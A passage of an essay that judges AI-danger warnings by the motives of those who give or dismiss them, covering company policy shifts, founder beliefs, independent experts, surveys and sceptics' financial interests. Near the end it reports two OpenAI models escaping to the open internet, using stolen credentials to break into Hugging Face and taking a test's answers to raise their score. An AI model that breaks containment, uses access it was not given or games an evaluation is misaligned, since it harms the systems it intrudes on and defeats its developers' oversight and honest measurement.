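Anthropic had warned more loudly than OpenAI but gave up less that summer. In February it withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if it couldn't control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. In August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).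 Anthropic may have been right, but a listener who judged the two companies only by how strongly they warned would have guessed wrong about which one stopped training.

Supporting a binding law can also burden a company. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules for the handful of leading developers and endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admitted that the company hadn't endorsed some of these bills before and said it had changed its mind because of recent jumps in ability. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, although in 2025 the company had asked California to accept compliance with other rules instead. Like DuPont in 1988, OpenAI changed its position when the evidence of danger and the likelihood of regulation were both growing,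 so the change alone doesn't show which one caused it.

### Founders who were already convinced

Even a very large sacrifice can at best prove that a company believes its own warning. How strongly that belief supports the warning depends on how the company's founders came to hold it.

Suppose only people who are already convinced that AI is enormously powerful and dangerous found AI companies. Then perhaps 90% of founders would believe in the danger if it were real, and 80% would believe in it if it weren't. These figures are also invented. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so proof that a founder was sincere would raise the 5% estimate to only 5.6%. On these figures, an honest founder's belief is slightly weaker evidence than the remedy seller's warning. The threat could still be inflated even if nobody had lied or been tempted to.

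Something like this probably did happen. According to the Obsolete Newsletter, the founders had long expected AI to have almost unlimited benefits and dangers. An employee of one leading company, who had discussed the matter privately with many of the people involved, told the journalist that their concern was usually genuine. But they had this concern before any of their models could do much, so it can't have come from what they saw in those models.

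Self-selection could also easily lead people at AI companies to underestimate the danger. Some researchers who tried to talk Altman and Musk out of starting OpenAI thought building such systems was itself the mistake, and people who think that mostly don't take jobs at AI companies. The people who do join tend to consider AI dangerous enough to matter but safe enough to build. Nobody can tell from the hiring alone whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

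A change of mind is more informative than a belief someone has always held. Altman had been reassuring people for several years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He called the break-in the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and he began to talk about slowing AI down to give society time to adapt. His old opinions can't fully explain this change, though the coming share sale might explain part of it.

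### Witnesses with no product to sell

The companies' motives matter less if people without those motives reach the same conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio stayed out of the big technology companies. They might enjoy the attention or gain research funding from alarm, but neither needs to persuade anyone that a particular company's model is powerful, so they are unlikely to raise a false alarm for commercial reasons. They also understand the technology. The website If Anyone Builds It mentions the late Pope and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and in 2023 put the chance that AI kills everyone at maybe 15%. They had nothing to sell either, but no special knowledge of how the models work.

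Experts without a stake are not fully independent of one another, since they read the same papers and know the same arguments. They also disagree. The Obsolete Newsletter linked to a paper by Hinton and 23 others as the view of the field's top researchers, and a reader fairly objected that the group wasn't a representative sample. Yann LeCun, whom the newsletter's writer ranked fourth by citations, dismisses the idea that AI might escape control, though he spent years working for Meta. Listing only the experts who worry would repeat the mistake of listing only the famous alarms that turned out false.

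A survey avoids that problem. In the 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Someone who starts from that survey's estimate shouldn't raise it much on learning that Hinton and Bengio are worried, since she has already counted the opinions of people like them. If she starts instead from the record of arms makers and antivirus companies, she should raise her estimate much more.

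### The interests of people who deny the danger

Sceptics who examine the motives of people who warn about AI should also examine those of people who reassure. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists, Baker is an investor, and Meta and Nvidia earn more if governments leave AI alone. According to Metz, Zuckerberg worried in 2014 that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook might harm the world by rushing into AI. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI by July 2026, so millions of people with savings also had a reason to hope the danger was small.

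The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If a seller would call its product safe 90% of the time when it was safe and 80% of the time when it wasn't, its reassurance should lower a 5% estimate that the product is dangerous only to about 4.5%. Most makers have reassured their customers, and cigarette companies did so while their product was killing them. Someone who dismisses Amodei because he has shares to sell but trusts Zuckerberg, who has models to promote, is applying Kaufmann's double standard in favour of good news.

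*If Anyone Builds It* goes further and argues that none of these motives bear on how a superintelligent machine would behave. Whether talking about danger is profitable has no effect on how real the danger is. This is correct, and the sceptic's argument can't show that AI is safe. But most people can't judge the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe. Motives are relevant to that decision, especially when a company describes tests that nobody outside it has seen.

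A company's motives for exaggerating matter much less once outsiders can check what its model did. Two OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and told law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face had no reason to invent a break-in to make OpenAI's models look powerful, so the chance that this was a false alarm is close to zero.

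As far as anyone has shown, the models broke in only to get a better score. The break-in is strong evidence that a leading developer failed to contain its own models, but much weaker evidence that a future model would try to kill anyone.
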